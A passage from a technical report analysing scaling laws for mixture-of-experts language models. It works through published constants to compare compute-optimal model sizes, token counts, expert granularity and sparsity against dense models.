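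The larger dense exponent in the α row does not by itself mean dense models have an advantage, because N_tot is much larger for an MoE. At an expansion rate of 64, an MoE block holds (8 × 64 + 4)d² = 516d² parameters, of which 12d² are active, so the total is 43 times the active count. A fair comparison has to hold FLOPs equal.

An MoE with 1 billion active parameters, 43 billion total parameters and G = 16 can be compared with a dense model that has 1 billion parameters, with both trained on the same 28.9 billion tokens.

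| | MoE | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Floor c | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Model term | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Data term | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Predicted loss | 2.47 | 2.92 |

Four fifths of the MoE's lead comes from the data term, so the argument depends heavily on that term's exponents, 0.147 for the MoE and 0.127 for the dense model. Doubling the tokens lowers the MoE's data term by 9.7% and the dense model's by 8.4%. If every model trains on the same 130 billion tokens, the gap between the two data terms stays constant. Under a compute-optimal rule, the number of tokens rises with the budget, so each increase in budget favours the MoE a little more.

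Krajewski and colleagues conclude that MoEs need longer training before they become competitive, because the data-term coefficient b is larger for the MoE than for the dense model (30.8 against 26.7). But with the published constants, the two models' data terms are equal at about 1,300 tokens. Every real run is longer than that, so this condition has no practical effect.

### Choosing size, tokens and granularity together

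To find the best configuration for a budget, Krajewski and colleagues minimised the predicted loss subject to this cost:

C = (6 × 12d² + 14 × d × R × G) × D × n_blocks

Here d is the model's width, R is the expansion rate and n_blocks is the number of blocks. The first term in the brackets is the usual six FLOPs per active parameter. The second is the router's compute, at 14 FLOPs per entry for R × G experts. Because the router's compute depends on width, the problem needs a rule relating width to depth, and they set d = 64 × n_blocks. That leaves a single variable, which a computer solves for numerically.

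| Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Best G | Budget (FLOPs) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.4 billion | 44 | 8 | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.133 |
| 1 billion | 28.9 billion | 29 | 16 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.491 |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 20 | 32 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 2.076 |
| 70 billion | 941 billion | 13 | 32 | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.694 |
| 1 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 8 | 64 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.367 |

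The best granularity rises with the training budget because the router takes a smaller share of the compute as the model widens. At 1 billion active parameters and a granularity of G = 16, routing adds 11% to the FLOPs. The loss is about 0.1 nats lower than at G = 1, and under their scaling law a G = 1 model would need roughly twice the compute to match it. Experts as wide as the ordinary feed-forward layer (G = 1) were almost never the best choice.

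Making experts smaller helps only up to a point. Performance declined at G = 64 in a model of width 256, where the router has about a million weights per block, twice as many as the active expert parameters. When Krajewski and colleagues measured time on an A100 chip instead of FLOPs, a model with 7 million active parameters trained fastest at G = 8. A later section covers other groups' more recent work on expert size with different routers and larger models.

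### The savings claim

When every choice was optimized for each architecture, the MoE had a lower predicted loss at every budget, and the gap widened as budgets grew. Krajewski and colleagues state that an MoE trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that this factor exceeds 40 once the budget passes 10²⁵. The first version, from February 2024, and the version published at ICML in July 2024 have the same figures and constants. The published version lists Jan Ludziejewski first instead, so later work often cites it under his name.

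The published constants are enough to check the claim at the lower end. The MoE in the example above used 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and reached a predicted loss of 2.47. Under the dense law, a dense model would need about 4 billion parameters and 175 billion tokens to match it. That run would take 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 22 times as many. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same calculation gives a reduction in compute of about 34 times rather than 40, though rounding in the published exponents could account for the difference.

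Both figures lie outside the range of the experiments. No MoE run used more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the claim for 10²⁰ extends the fit by a factor of five and the claim for 10²⁵ by a factor of 500,000. The dense predictions extrapolate further, because they are for runs that use 20 or 40 times as much compute as the MoE. At the top of the range the predicted loss is 1.37, well below 1.82, the lowest loss possible at any budget under the corrected Chinchilla law. The two numbers are hard to compare because the text and tokenisers differ, but a fitted floor of 0.47 is a weak basis for predicting losses so far outside the experiments.

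The evidence for a *widening* gap depends on small differences between fitted exponents. Ignoring the compute used for routing, the loss above the floor at the best split falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β). The size of this exponent is 0.0645 for the MoE and 0.0632 for the dense models. Krajewski and colleagues tested the stability of their fit by dropping the 20% of runs with the lowest loss, and described the formula as almost unchanged. However, the data exponent fell from 0.147 to 0.140, and the combined exponent fell to 0.0628. Compared with the original dense fit, that would make the gap narrow very slowly, before counting any gain from smaller experts. A smaller set of runs with an expansion rate of 16 gives 0.0715, which would widen the gap much faster. The evidence for the MoE's lead itself is stronger, because a factor of 20 is far too large for rounding to reverse. Savings estimates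 still vary widely between studies, for reasons covered in a later section.

### Does the reply explain the earlier result?

Krajewski and colleagues did not dispute Clark and colleagues' measurements, but argued that the two studies agree once the number of tokens is held fixed. Very large models trained on a fixed amount of text are badly undertrained, and the group says that dense models overtake MoEs in that regime. In an appendix, they set their dense and MoE scaling laws equal and find that the crossing point is 251 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens, 1.9 trillion for 130 billion tokens and 10 trillion for 1 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal developer would never train models that large on so few tokens.

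The calculation does not support this reading. It uses the same N for both architectures, but N in the MoE law is the total parameter count, so the dense model does 43 times as many FLOPs per token as the MoE. The constants also put the dense model ahead below the crossing point and the MoE ahead above it, the reverse of what the appendix describes. With equal active parameters and 130 billion training tokens, the MoE leads at every size, though its advantage narrows from 0.39 nats at 15 million active parameters to 0.27 at a trillion.

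Krajewski and colleagues' laws therefore describe large undertrained models differently from Clark and colleagues' law, and neither study tested that regime. Krajewski and colleagues trained their MoEs on at least 330 tokens per active parameter, over seven times what their law recommends for a 100-million-parameter model. Clark and colleagues' main sweep used at least 100. Their 7-billion-parameter check came closest to the conditions of a real large run. They compared the MoE with its dense counterpart after 100 billion tokens, about 14 per active parameter, and the experts still clearly helped.

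Even without the appendix, the earlier law is unsuitable for allocation because a formula without D cannot compare a larger model with a longer run, and its cutoff refers to a model that no sensible budget would produce. Independent evidence also counts against the idea that experts lose their value as budgets grow. Using different models and a different fitting method, Abnar and colleagues found that the benefit of sparsity neither diminished nor clearly grew as the training budget increased.

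Ludziejewski and colleagues later built both patterns into a single formula, in which the benefit of experts shrinks as the model grows if the number of tokens is fixed, and increases with more tokens if the model size is fixed. They kept Clark and colleagues' saturating transform and let the number of experts vary, whereas Krajewski and colleagues had fixed the expansion rate because their computing resources were limited.

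## The joint law for active parameters, tokens and experts

Ludziejewski and colleagues assume that a Chinchilla law holds for any fixed number of experts, with different constants for 8 experts per layer than for 32, for example. A dense model is the case of one expert. Their joint law writes the constants as functions of the number of experts E, so a single formula covers every combination of active parameters, tokens and experts.

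### One Chinchilla law for each number of experts

For a fixed E, the predicted loss is:

L = c + m/N_act^μ + n/D^ν

As in the dense law, m/N_act^μ is the model term and n/D^ν is the data term. The floor c is 1.3637 for every E, on the reasoning that irreducible loss is a property of the text and does not depend on the architecture. The other four constants vary with E:

m = 35.91/Ê^0.2285

μ = 0.1889 − 0.0098 × ln Ê

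n = 35.98 × Ê^0.5529

ν = 0.1775 + 0.0259 × ln Ê

Ê is the adjusted expert count from Clark and colleagues' law, with new constants that make it 2.07 for a dense model and keep it below 290. With E = 32 experts, Ê is 29.7 and its natural logarithm is 3.39, so μ = 0.1889 − 0.0332 = 0.1557 and ν = 0.1775 + 0.0878 = 0.265. A developer needs only the constants below, which come from the same calculation for each E.

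| Experts E | m | μ (size exponent) | n | ν (data exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.364 | 0.1817 | 53.984 | 0.1965 |
| 2 | 27.798 | 0.1780 | 66.840 | 0.2065 |
| 4 | 24.846 | 0.1731 | 87.702 | 0.2192 |
| 8 | 21.833 | 0.1676 | 119.913 | 0.2338 |
| 16 | 19.016 | 0.1617 | 167.507 | 0.2494 |
| 32 | 16.542 | 0.1557 | 234.673 | 0.2652 |

Removing the floor and the data term leaves Clark and colleagues' bilinear formula. The logarithms inside the exponents let the benefit of experts depend on model size and run length. The fit could have given these logarithmic terms either sign. In the fitted law, μ falls with E, as in Clark and colleagues' results, and ν rises with E, as in Krajewski and colleagues' results.

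At 1 billion active parameters, the joint law predicts that an MoE with 32 experts will lead a dense model of the same active size, trained on the same tokens, by 0.05 nats after 2 billion tokens, 0.12 after 16 billion and 0.14 after 130 billion. At 130 billion tokens, the predicted lead shrinks to 0.07 nats when the active size rises to 937 billion, where Clark and colleagues placed their cutoff, but it never reaches zero, however large the model. The joint law therefore reproduces the decline that Clark and colleagues measured but not the cutoff.

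The coefficient n more than quadruples between 1 and 32 experts, which puts MoEs at a disadvantage in short runs. The dense model has a smaller data term than the 32-expert model up to about 1.9 billion tokens, where the two terms are equal. This point falls inside the range of the experiments, whereas the equivalent point in Krajewski and colleagues' law was about 1,300 tokens, too few to matter.

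### The runs behind the fit

The preprint reports over 280 training runs and the version published at ICML in 2025 reports 270, but both give the same coefficients. The runs cover about 50 model configurations, with 79 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 5.0 billion total parameters, trained on 500 million to 80 billion tokens. The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. Each layer had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 experts, each as wide as the ordinary feed-forward layer (G = 1), and sent each token to one expert.

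Many design choices guarded against the distortions that had misled Kaplan and colleagues. The learning rate rose over the first 130 million tokens, stayed constant, and then fell to zero over the last fifth of the run. To save compute, a longer run could resume from a checkpoint saved before a shorter run's final decay, and each run still completed its own decay. The batch size started at 64,000 tokens and rose to 256,000 after the first billion. The peak learning rate depended on the number of experts, under a rule that a later section examines. Experts had a fixed capacity during training, but the routers dropped no more than 10% of tokens, mostly in the first and last layers. The group raised the capacity for the final loss measurement so that no tokens were dropped.

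Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the law from many combinations of initial values, giving less weight to runs that had performed badly. They held out the 30 runs with the lowest loss to test extrapolation. The root-mean-square error was 0.0062 on the runs used for fitting and 0.0039 on the 30 others, with a largest single error of 0.018. The test was not fully independent, because they chose among the candidate fits by the sum of their errors on both sets.

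They also fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each of the six numbers of experts. Together these laws have 30 constants, while the joint law has 11. The separate laws did slightly better on the fitting runs, at 0.0059, and slightly worse on the others, at 0.0041. Since the 19 extra constants made almost no improvement, this is good evidence that the formulas for m, μ, n and ν describe the effect of E within the range of the experiments.

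### Solving for the best split at 10²¹ FLOPs

For a fixed E, the joint law has the same form as the dense law, so the earlier derivation carries over with N_act in place of N. On a fixed budget the best split satisfies μm/N_act^μ = νn/D^ν, which gives:

N_act = (μm/νn)^(1/(μ+ν)) × (C/6)^(ν/(μ+ν))

D = C/(6 × N_act)

These formulas need positive exponents. Ludziejewski and colleagues write the terms as m × N^μ and n × D^ν and report negative values for μ and ν, but the closed formula in their main text is correct only for positive ones. With the negative values and a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, it gives a dense model with 181 billion parameters trained on 0.9 billion tokens. The derivation in the appendix of the published version has the extra minus sign that negative exponents require.

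For 32 experts and a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the steps are:

1. μm = 0.1557 × 16.542 = 2.576, and νn = 0.2652 × 234.673 = 62.24. Their ratio is 0.0414.
2. The exponents add up to 0.4209, and 1/0.4209 = 2.376. Raising the ratio to that power gives 5.17 × 10⁻⁴.
3. C/6 is 1.667 × 10²⁰. Raised to the power 0.2652/0.4209 = 0.6301, it becomes 5.51 × 10¹².
4. N_act is the product, 2.85 × 10⁹, or 2.85 billion active parameters.
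5. D = 1.667 × 10²⁰ / 2.85 × 10⁹ = 5.84 × 10¹⁰, or 58.4 billion tokens.

The same steps for a dense model give 5.7 billion parameters and, apart from rounding, the published 29.3 billion tokens. The predicted losses are:

- Dense: 1.364 + 0.513 + 0.474 = 2.350
- 32 experts: 1.364 + 0.558 + 0.327 = 2.249

At the best split, a dense model's loss above the floor falls as C to the power −μν/(μ+ν), and this exponent is −0.0944. To reach a total loss of 2.249, the dense model has to reduce its loss above the floor from 0.986 to 0.885, so its budget must grow by a factor of (0.986/0.885)^(1/0.0944), or about 3.1. At that budget, it would have 10 billion parameters and train on 51 billion tokens.

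The MoE saves two thirds of the compute but needs much more memory. Under the group's rule that the number of blocks is the model's width divided by 64, a model with 2.85 billion active parameters has a width of about 2,340. The formula for total parameters then gives 59 billion, which is ten times the size of the dense model trained on the same budget and almost six times the size of the dense model that reaches the same loss. A later section covers the case where memory is also limited.

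| Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Predicted loss | Dense budget for the same loss (FLOPs) | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 billion | 29.3 billion | 5 | 2.350 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 5.7 billion |
| 2 | 5.0 billion | 33.0 billion | 7 | 2.334 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8.3 billion |
| 4 | 4.4 billion | 38.0 billion | 9 | 2.317 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 12.9 billion |
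| 8 | 3.8 billion | 44.3 billion | 12 | 2.295 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 20.7 billion |
| 16 | 3.3 billion | 51.2 billion | 16 | 2.272 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 34.4 billion |
| 32 | 2.85 billion | 58.4 billion | 20 | 2.249 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 59 billion |

At a fixed budget, every doubling of the number of experts lowers the loss, reduces the optimal number of active parameters and increases the optimal number of training tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues state as a general finding that a developer who adds experts without raising the budget should use fewer active parameters and train on more tokens.

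The dense row has only 5 tokens per parameter, which is surprising next to the Chinchilla rule of 20. The two studies used different text, tokenisers and learning rate schedules, any of which could change the ratio. If the joint law is right, a developer who trained a dense model at 20 would lose about 9% of the budget. It would be risky to take the 20 tokens per active parameter in the bottom row as confirmation that Chinchilla's ratio suits MoEs, because the same fit puts the dense ratio at 5. The roughly fourfold increase in tokens per active parameter from one expert to 32 is more likely to hold in another setup than either ratio.

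### Why more experts call for a smaller model

The law can predict the effect of adding experts separately from the effect of then changing the split between active parameters and tokens. Suppose a model keeps the dense optimum of 5.7 billion active parameters and 29.3 billion tokens but has 32 experts in every layer. The model term falls slightly, from 0.513 to 0.501, and the data term falls much more, from 0.474 to 0.393. The loss drops from 2.350 to 2.258.

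However, the best split between parameters and tokens for the dense model is no longer the best with 32 experts. For the dense model, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens each lowered the loss by 0.0009 nats. With 32 experts, 1% more tokens lowers it by 0.0010 nats and 1% more parameters by only 0.0008, so it is better to train a somewhat smaller model on more tokens. The two gains are equal again at 2.85 billion active parameters.

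This comes from the change in the exponents. Going from a dense model to one with 32 experts raises ν from 0.197 to 0.265, so doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 16.8% instead of 12.7%. The exponent μ falls from 0.182 to 0.156, so doubling the active size cuts the model term by 10.2% instead of 11.8%.

Changing the split between model size and tokens lowers the loss by only another 0.009 nats, about a tenth of the total improvement. A developer who added 32 experts without changing the model size or run length would waste about 10% of the budget. As with dense models, the isoFLOP curve for MoEs is flat near the optimum, so a split that is slightly off raises the loss very little.

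Most of the improvement is in the data term, which is odd if experts work by adding capacity, because extra capacity should reduce the loss from having too few parameters. Krajewski and colleagues' law also put most of the MoE's lead in the data term. The two terms are named for how they vary with N_act and D, and a fit cannot show that the loss in each has the cause its name suggests. One plausible explanation is that a larger store of expert parameters lets the model learn more from each additional token, which would appear in the fit as a better data exponent. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

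### Smaller and larger budgets

The direction of the shift is the same at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs, but its size changes a lot.

| Experts | Active parameters at 10²⁰ | Tokens at 10²⁰ | Tokens per active parameter | Loss | Active parameters at 10²² | Tokens at 10²² | Tokens per active parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 | 2.590 | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 | 2.157 |
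| 2 | 1.5 billion | 11.4 billion | 8 | 2.573 | 17.4 billion | 96 billion | 6 | 2.143 |
| 4 | 1.2 billion | 13.9 billion | 12 | 2.554 | 15.8 billion | 105.4 billion | 7 | 2.127 |
| 8 | 990 million | 17 billion | 17 | 2.530 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8 | 2.107 |
| 16 | 810 million | 20.7 billion | 26 | 2.502 | 13.2 billion | 126.5 billion | 10 | 2.088 |
| 32 | 669 million | 24.9 billion | 37 | 2.473 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 | 2.070 |

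Going from 1 to 32 experts multiplies the best number of tokens per active parameter by 6.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 4.0 at 10²¹ and 2.4 at 10²². The exponents that cause this increase also make it shrink as the budget grows. At the best split, the ratio of the model term to the data term is the same at every budget. With 32 experts, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by a larger factor than doubling the active parameters cuts the model term, so active parameters have to grow faster than tokens to keep that ratio constant. Ten times the budget therefore means 4.3 times the active parameters and 2.3 times the tokens, compared with 3.3 times the parameters and 3.0 times the tokens for a dense model.

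The law predicts that the best 32-expert model has fewer active parameters than the best dense model below about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, and more above it. With fewer experts, the crossing comes somewhat later, at up to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the law recommends 945 billion active parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens for 32 experts, or about two tokens per active parameter. The largest run in the study used only 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so these figures are more useful as a warning about extrapolation than as guidance for training large models.

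The compute savings, by contrast, grow slowly with the budget. A dense model needs 2.9 times the compute to match 32 experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.1 times at 10²¹ and 3.4 times at 10²². The savings grow because the loss above the floor falls slightly faster with 32 experts, as C^−0.0981, than with a dense model, as C^−0.0944. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, tabulates this exponent for every E and finds that its magnitude has almost stopped rising by 16 experts, where it is 0.0980.

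### How far the evidence supports the shift

The 32-expert results come from 18 runs across four model sizes, none with more than 321 million active parameters. No run used more than 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the 32-expert optimum at 10²¹ FLOPs is an extrapolation by a factor of 32 in budget and 9 in active size. The dense optimum at 10²¹ is better supported because the dense runs used up to half that budget.

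Ludziejewski and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by refitting the law 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the runs. The table gives the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results. The paper calls this range a 90% interval, but it covers the middle 80% of the results.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Dense: parameters | 32 experts: active parameters | Dense: tokens | 32 experts: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
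| 10²⁰ | 1.5–2.1 billion | 0.56–1.2 billion | 7.9–11.1 billion | 13.7–29.8 billion |
| 10²¹ | 4.5–7.8 billion | 1.6–6.5 billion | 21.4–37.3 billion | 25.7–104.1 billion |
| 10²² | 13.3–30.0 billion | 4.4–34.5 billion | 55.5–125.3 billion | 48.4–380.6 billion |

At 10²⁰ FLOPs the dense and 32-expert ranges do not overlap, so the shift towards a smaller model and more tokens is well supported there. At 10²¹ they overlap, and at 10²² the 32-expert range contains the dense range. The optimum may still shift at these larger budgets, because the ranges describe each optimum separately, and refitting on a different subset of runs can move both optima in the same direction. The uncertainty has a moderate practical effect. According to the fitted law, training a 32-expert model at either end of its range at 10²¹ FLOPs would waste between 7% and 14% of the budget.

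An independent measurement supports the direction of the shift. Tian and colleagues trained dense models and MoEs on the same text, with budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by their count, and for each budget picked out the size and run length with the lowest loss. They did not have to assume any formula for how experts affect the data term. Their MoEs used 4 of 64 experts plus one shared expert, or 13 stored experts for every active one, so the nearest row of the joint law is E = 16. Converted to this report's units, their fitted lines give these optima at 10²¹ FLOPs:

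| | Dense: parameters | Dense: tokens | MoE: active parameters | MoE: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 4.4 billion | 38 billion | 2.7 billion | 61 billion |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, E = 16 | 5.7 billion | 29 billion | 3.3 billion | 51 billion |

The two groups' results agree closely despite different data, expert sizes and methods, but they show opposite trends as budgets grow. In Tian and colleagues' fit, the best dense model is 1.5 times the active size of the best MoE at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.7 times at 10²². In the joint law at E = 16, the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.4 over the same range. Both fits extrapolate beyond their data before 10²² FLOPs, and the two studies do not settle which trend is right.

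Zhao, Fu and colleagues at Tencent (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, disagree about the direction itself. They trained 446 models and fitted a law with five inputs: tokens, total parameters, active parameters, the number of active experts and the share of those experts that run on every token. When they refitted the joint law to their own results, it predicted them less accurately than their law did. That is not a strong objection, because they had deliberately varied two things that the joint law has no inputs for.

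The structure of their law matters more. Its data term, b/D^β, has the same constants whatever the number of experts, because their loss curves for different token counts looked parallel. It also adds a penalty for having too many active parameters relative to the total, and this penalty shrinks as the total grows. On a fixed budget, the best active size therefore increases with total parameters, whereas under the joint law it decreases. However, their fitting runs covered only 10 billion to 50 billion tokens, compared with 500 million to 80 billion for the joint law, so they were less able to detect a change in the data exponent. Tian and colleagues' direct measurements also favour the joint law on this point.

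There is no theoretical explanation for the rising data exponent either. Zoubeirou a Mayaki derived a worst-case bound on the error of an MoE that learns a smooth function from a limited sample. The bound relates the data exponent ν to the size exponent μ by ν = μ/(1 + μ). With the joint law's size exponents, it predicts that the data exponent falls from 0.154 for dense models to 0.135 for 32 experts, whereas the fitted value rises from 0.197 to 0.265. Zoubeirou a Mayaki suggests that the floor estimate, the training schedules or the limited sample might account for the gap. The comparison uses the published coefficients, so it adds no new evidence that the exponent rises. For now the case for spending an MoE's budget on more tokens is empirical, and it is strongest at budgets of around 10²⁰ FLOPs, close to those of the runs it is based on.

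## Whether there is a best level of sparsity at a fixed number of FLOPs

Under the joint law, every doubling of the number of experts lowers the loss at a fixed training budget, but Ludziejewski and colleagues trained no model with more than 32 experts per layer. Whether the gains continue beyond that depends on whether the total number of parameters can grow with the number of experts. If it can, most studies find that the loss keeps falling up to the sparsest models they trained. If chip memory or some other limit fixes the total, there is a best level of sparsity, which changes with the model's size and the budget.

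### How the isoFLOP surfaces work

Abnar and colleagues at Apple studied both cases with the same set of training runs. They trained models with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98% of their experts idle, at five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. In their formulas, sparsity S is the fraction of experts that are idle, 1 − K/E.

Adding sparsity as a second variable turns an isoFLOP curve into a surface, and Abnar and colleagues fitted one surface per budget:

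L = k₀ + k₁x + k₂x² + k₃y + k₄y² + k₅xy + k₆(xy)²

Here x is the logarithm of the total parameter count and y is −log(1 − S). Each halving of the share of active experts raises y by the same amount, so going from 50% to 75% idle raises y as much as going from 0 to 50%. On models left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01 nats. Abnar and colleagues also fitted a separate parabola for every combination of sparsity and budget and found the same trends.

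### When the total size can grow

For each level of sparsity, the surface gives the model size with the lowest loss. Abnar and colleagues compared these lowest losses and found that the loss fell with every increase in sparsity at all five budgets. The best models had 98% of their experts idle, the highest sparsity tested. As sparsity rose, the best total size increased and the best active size decreased.

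Idle experts add almost no FLOPs. The extra experts give the model more capacity to fit the text, and a smaller active part lets it train on more tokens with the same FLOPs. An optimum at 98%, the edge of the tested range, shows only that the best level is no lower than that. It could be 99%, or more sparsity could always help. Sarkar and colleagues also found the optimum at the edge of their range when their budget counted only FLOPs.

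*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters, describes a similar experiment with the active size fixed. Each small test model ran 8 routed experts per token and one shared expert, and Moonshot varied the ratio of total experts to active experts from 8 to 64. The loss fell with each increase in the ratio. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with a ratio of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as models with a ratio of 48. Those with a ratio of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and those with a ratio of 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

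Those figures imply that raising sparsity from 8 to 16 reduces the FLOPs needed by a factor of 1.22, and going from 16 to 32 reduces them by 1.21. Going from 32 to 48 gives a factor of 1.15, though that is only a 1.5-fold increase in sparsity. The gain per doubling therefore shows no sign of shrinking, and is close to the average of 1.25 that the joint law gives at 10²¹ FLOPs. Moonshot still stopped at 48, with 8 of 384 experts active, because more experts make the training system more complicated. The test runs used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs, while K2's run took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the choice relies on the trend holding at a budget thousands of times larger.

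Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, is sparser than K2 by the share of experts it runs, one in 56 against one in 48, but slightly less sparse measured by parameters, at 0.963 against 0.969. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists a sparser mixture-of-experts design among the changes that, according to Moonshot, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

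*Towards More Effective and Economic Sparsely-Activated Model* (2021) found that models running one expert per token stopped improving at 32 experts, a limit it calls a "sparsity ceiling". Running more experts per token removed the limit. Kimi K2's tests ran eight, which may be why their results kept improving past that point. The joint law's runs used one expert per token and ended at 32, so they could not have shown a decline beyond that number.

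Even when only FLOPs are counted, there must eventually be a best level of sparsity, because the router scores every expert for every token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists router scoring among the factors that prevent sparsity from rising without bound. A rough estimate puts this limit at a large number of experts. It assumes that each doubling of experts cuts compute by a factor of 1.21, each router entry takes 14 FLOPs, and a block of width d has 16d² other active parameters. Under these assumptions, doubling stops saving compute when the number of experts passes about 1.8 times the width, or roughly 1,900 experts for a model of width 1,024. A FLOPs count leaves out the survey's other factors, such as moving tokens between chips.

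### When the total size is fixed

When the total number of parameters is fixed, a sparser model has fewer active parameters. It can therefore train on more text with the same number of FLOPs, but it does less computation on each token. Abnar and colleagues found that the loss is then a parabolic function of sparsity, with its minimum at an intermediate level.

The best level of sparsity depends on whether the model is short of tokens or active parameters. A small model with a large compute budget already trains on plenty of tokens, so removing active parameters hurts it. Up to about 500 million total parameters, dense models did best at most budgets. A large dense model on the same budget would train on too few tokens, and sparsity allows more by reducing the FLOPs per token. Above a certain size, which depends on the budget, more sparsity always helped within the tested range.

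Abnar and colleagues contradict themselves about how the training budget affects the best sparsity. In their section on training budgets, they write that the best sparsity at a fixed total size falls as the budget grows, but in their closing discussion they write that it rises. The discussion cites the appendix, which reports that a larger budget generally reduces the best sparsity. The fitted surfaces in the appendix also show a size below which dense models beat every MoE, and this threshold rises with the budget. Both findings support the first claim, so the statement in the discussion appears to be a mistake.

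The mechanism is also a reason to expect the best sparsity to fall as the FLOP budget grows. With a larger budget, the same model can be trained on more tokens, so the data term shrinks and the shortage of active parameters becomes the bigger source of loss. The developer should then use some of the extra FLOPs to run more experts per token.

### A law with a sparsity term

Abnar and colleagues also fitted a single formula that covers all the budgets. With their constants rounded, it is:

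L = 0.94 + 16,613/N_tot^0.596 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.167 + 17.26/((1 − S)^0.160 × N_tot^0.160)

The first three terms are a Chinchilla law in total parameters. The fourth, the sparsity term, falls as more experts are inactive. The fifth is an interaction between sparsity and size. Its two exponents are almost equal, and (1 − S) × N_tot is roughly the number of active parameters, so the term penalizes a small active model.

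The table uses this formula at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, assuming the active share of parameters is 1 − S. Every column except the last is for a model with 1 billion total parameters. The last column is for a model with 1 billion active parameters, whose total grows to 50 billion at 98% sparsity.

| Idle experts S | Tokens | Data term | Sparsity term | Interaction term | Loss, total fixed | Loss, active size fixed |
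|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 billion | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 0.50 | 33 billion | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 2.51 | 2.53 |
| 0.90 | 167 billion | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| 0.95 | 333 billion | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.02 | 2.47 | 2.36 |
| 0.98 | 833 billion | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 2.54 | 2.32 |

With the total size fixed, the interaction term eventually grows faster than the data and sparsity terms shrink as sparsity rises, and the loss is lowest at about S = 0.87. With the active size fixed, the interaction term hardly changes and no other term rises, so the loss has no minimum.

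Solving for the lowest point at other sizes and budgets gives the best share of idle experts:

| Total parameters | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 10 billion | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The best sparsity falls as the budget grows and rises with model size, which again agrees with the appendix. The exact levels are less reliable. For a 500-million-parameter model at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the formula puts the best level at 0.77, while on the surfaces a dense model is best at most budgets. Abnar and colleagues fitted the formula to compute-optimal models, so the fit used little data on small models trained for far longer than is efficient.

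The formula is also least accurate where sparsity is highest. Abnar and colleagues tested it on the models with 98% of their experts idle, all of which they had left out of the fit. The mean squared error was 0.00056 on the models used for fitting and 0.0058 on the held-out ones, or typical errors of about 0.02 and 0.08 nats. An error of 0.08 nats is about as large as the difference between the 90% and 98% rows in the last column of the table. So the evidence that loss keeps falling up to 98% sparsity comes from the training runs, and the formula adds little to it.

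The sparsity term also changes the lowest loss a model can reach, because it does not shrink with more parameters or tokens. Under the formula, the loss of a dense model with unlimited size and data would level off at 1.40 nats, and that of a 98% sparse model at 1.18. This cannot be literally true, because an unlimited dense model could reproduce whatever a sparse one computes. The joint law avoids the problem by giving models the same lowest loss regardless of their number of experts.

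### How the best active share changes with model size

The 446 training runs of Zhao and colleagues provide a second estimate of the best level of sparsity at a fixed total size. They held total parameters and tokens constant and raised the active size by using fewer, wider experts. The loss fell at first and then rose. Wider experts give each token more computation, but the router has fewer experts to choose from, and eventually the layer loses the advantage of being an MoE.

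Their law represents the two effects with a term that falls as the active size grows and a penalty proportional to the active share, N_act/N_tot. The best share, which balances the two, is 43% for a model with 21 billion total parameters, 27% for 235 billion and 20% for a trillion, so larger models should be sparser. These recommendations are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the fit had 3.4 billion parameters and Zhao and colleagues tested the law on models of up to 9 billion.

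These shares are far above what developers use; Kimi K2's, for example, is about 3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers stop raising the active share when one more percentage point would lower the loss by less than 0.005 nats. This rule gives an active share of 9% at 21 billion parameters and 5% at a trillion.

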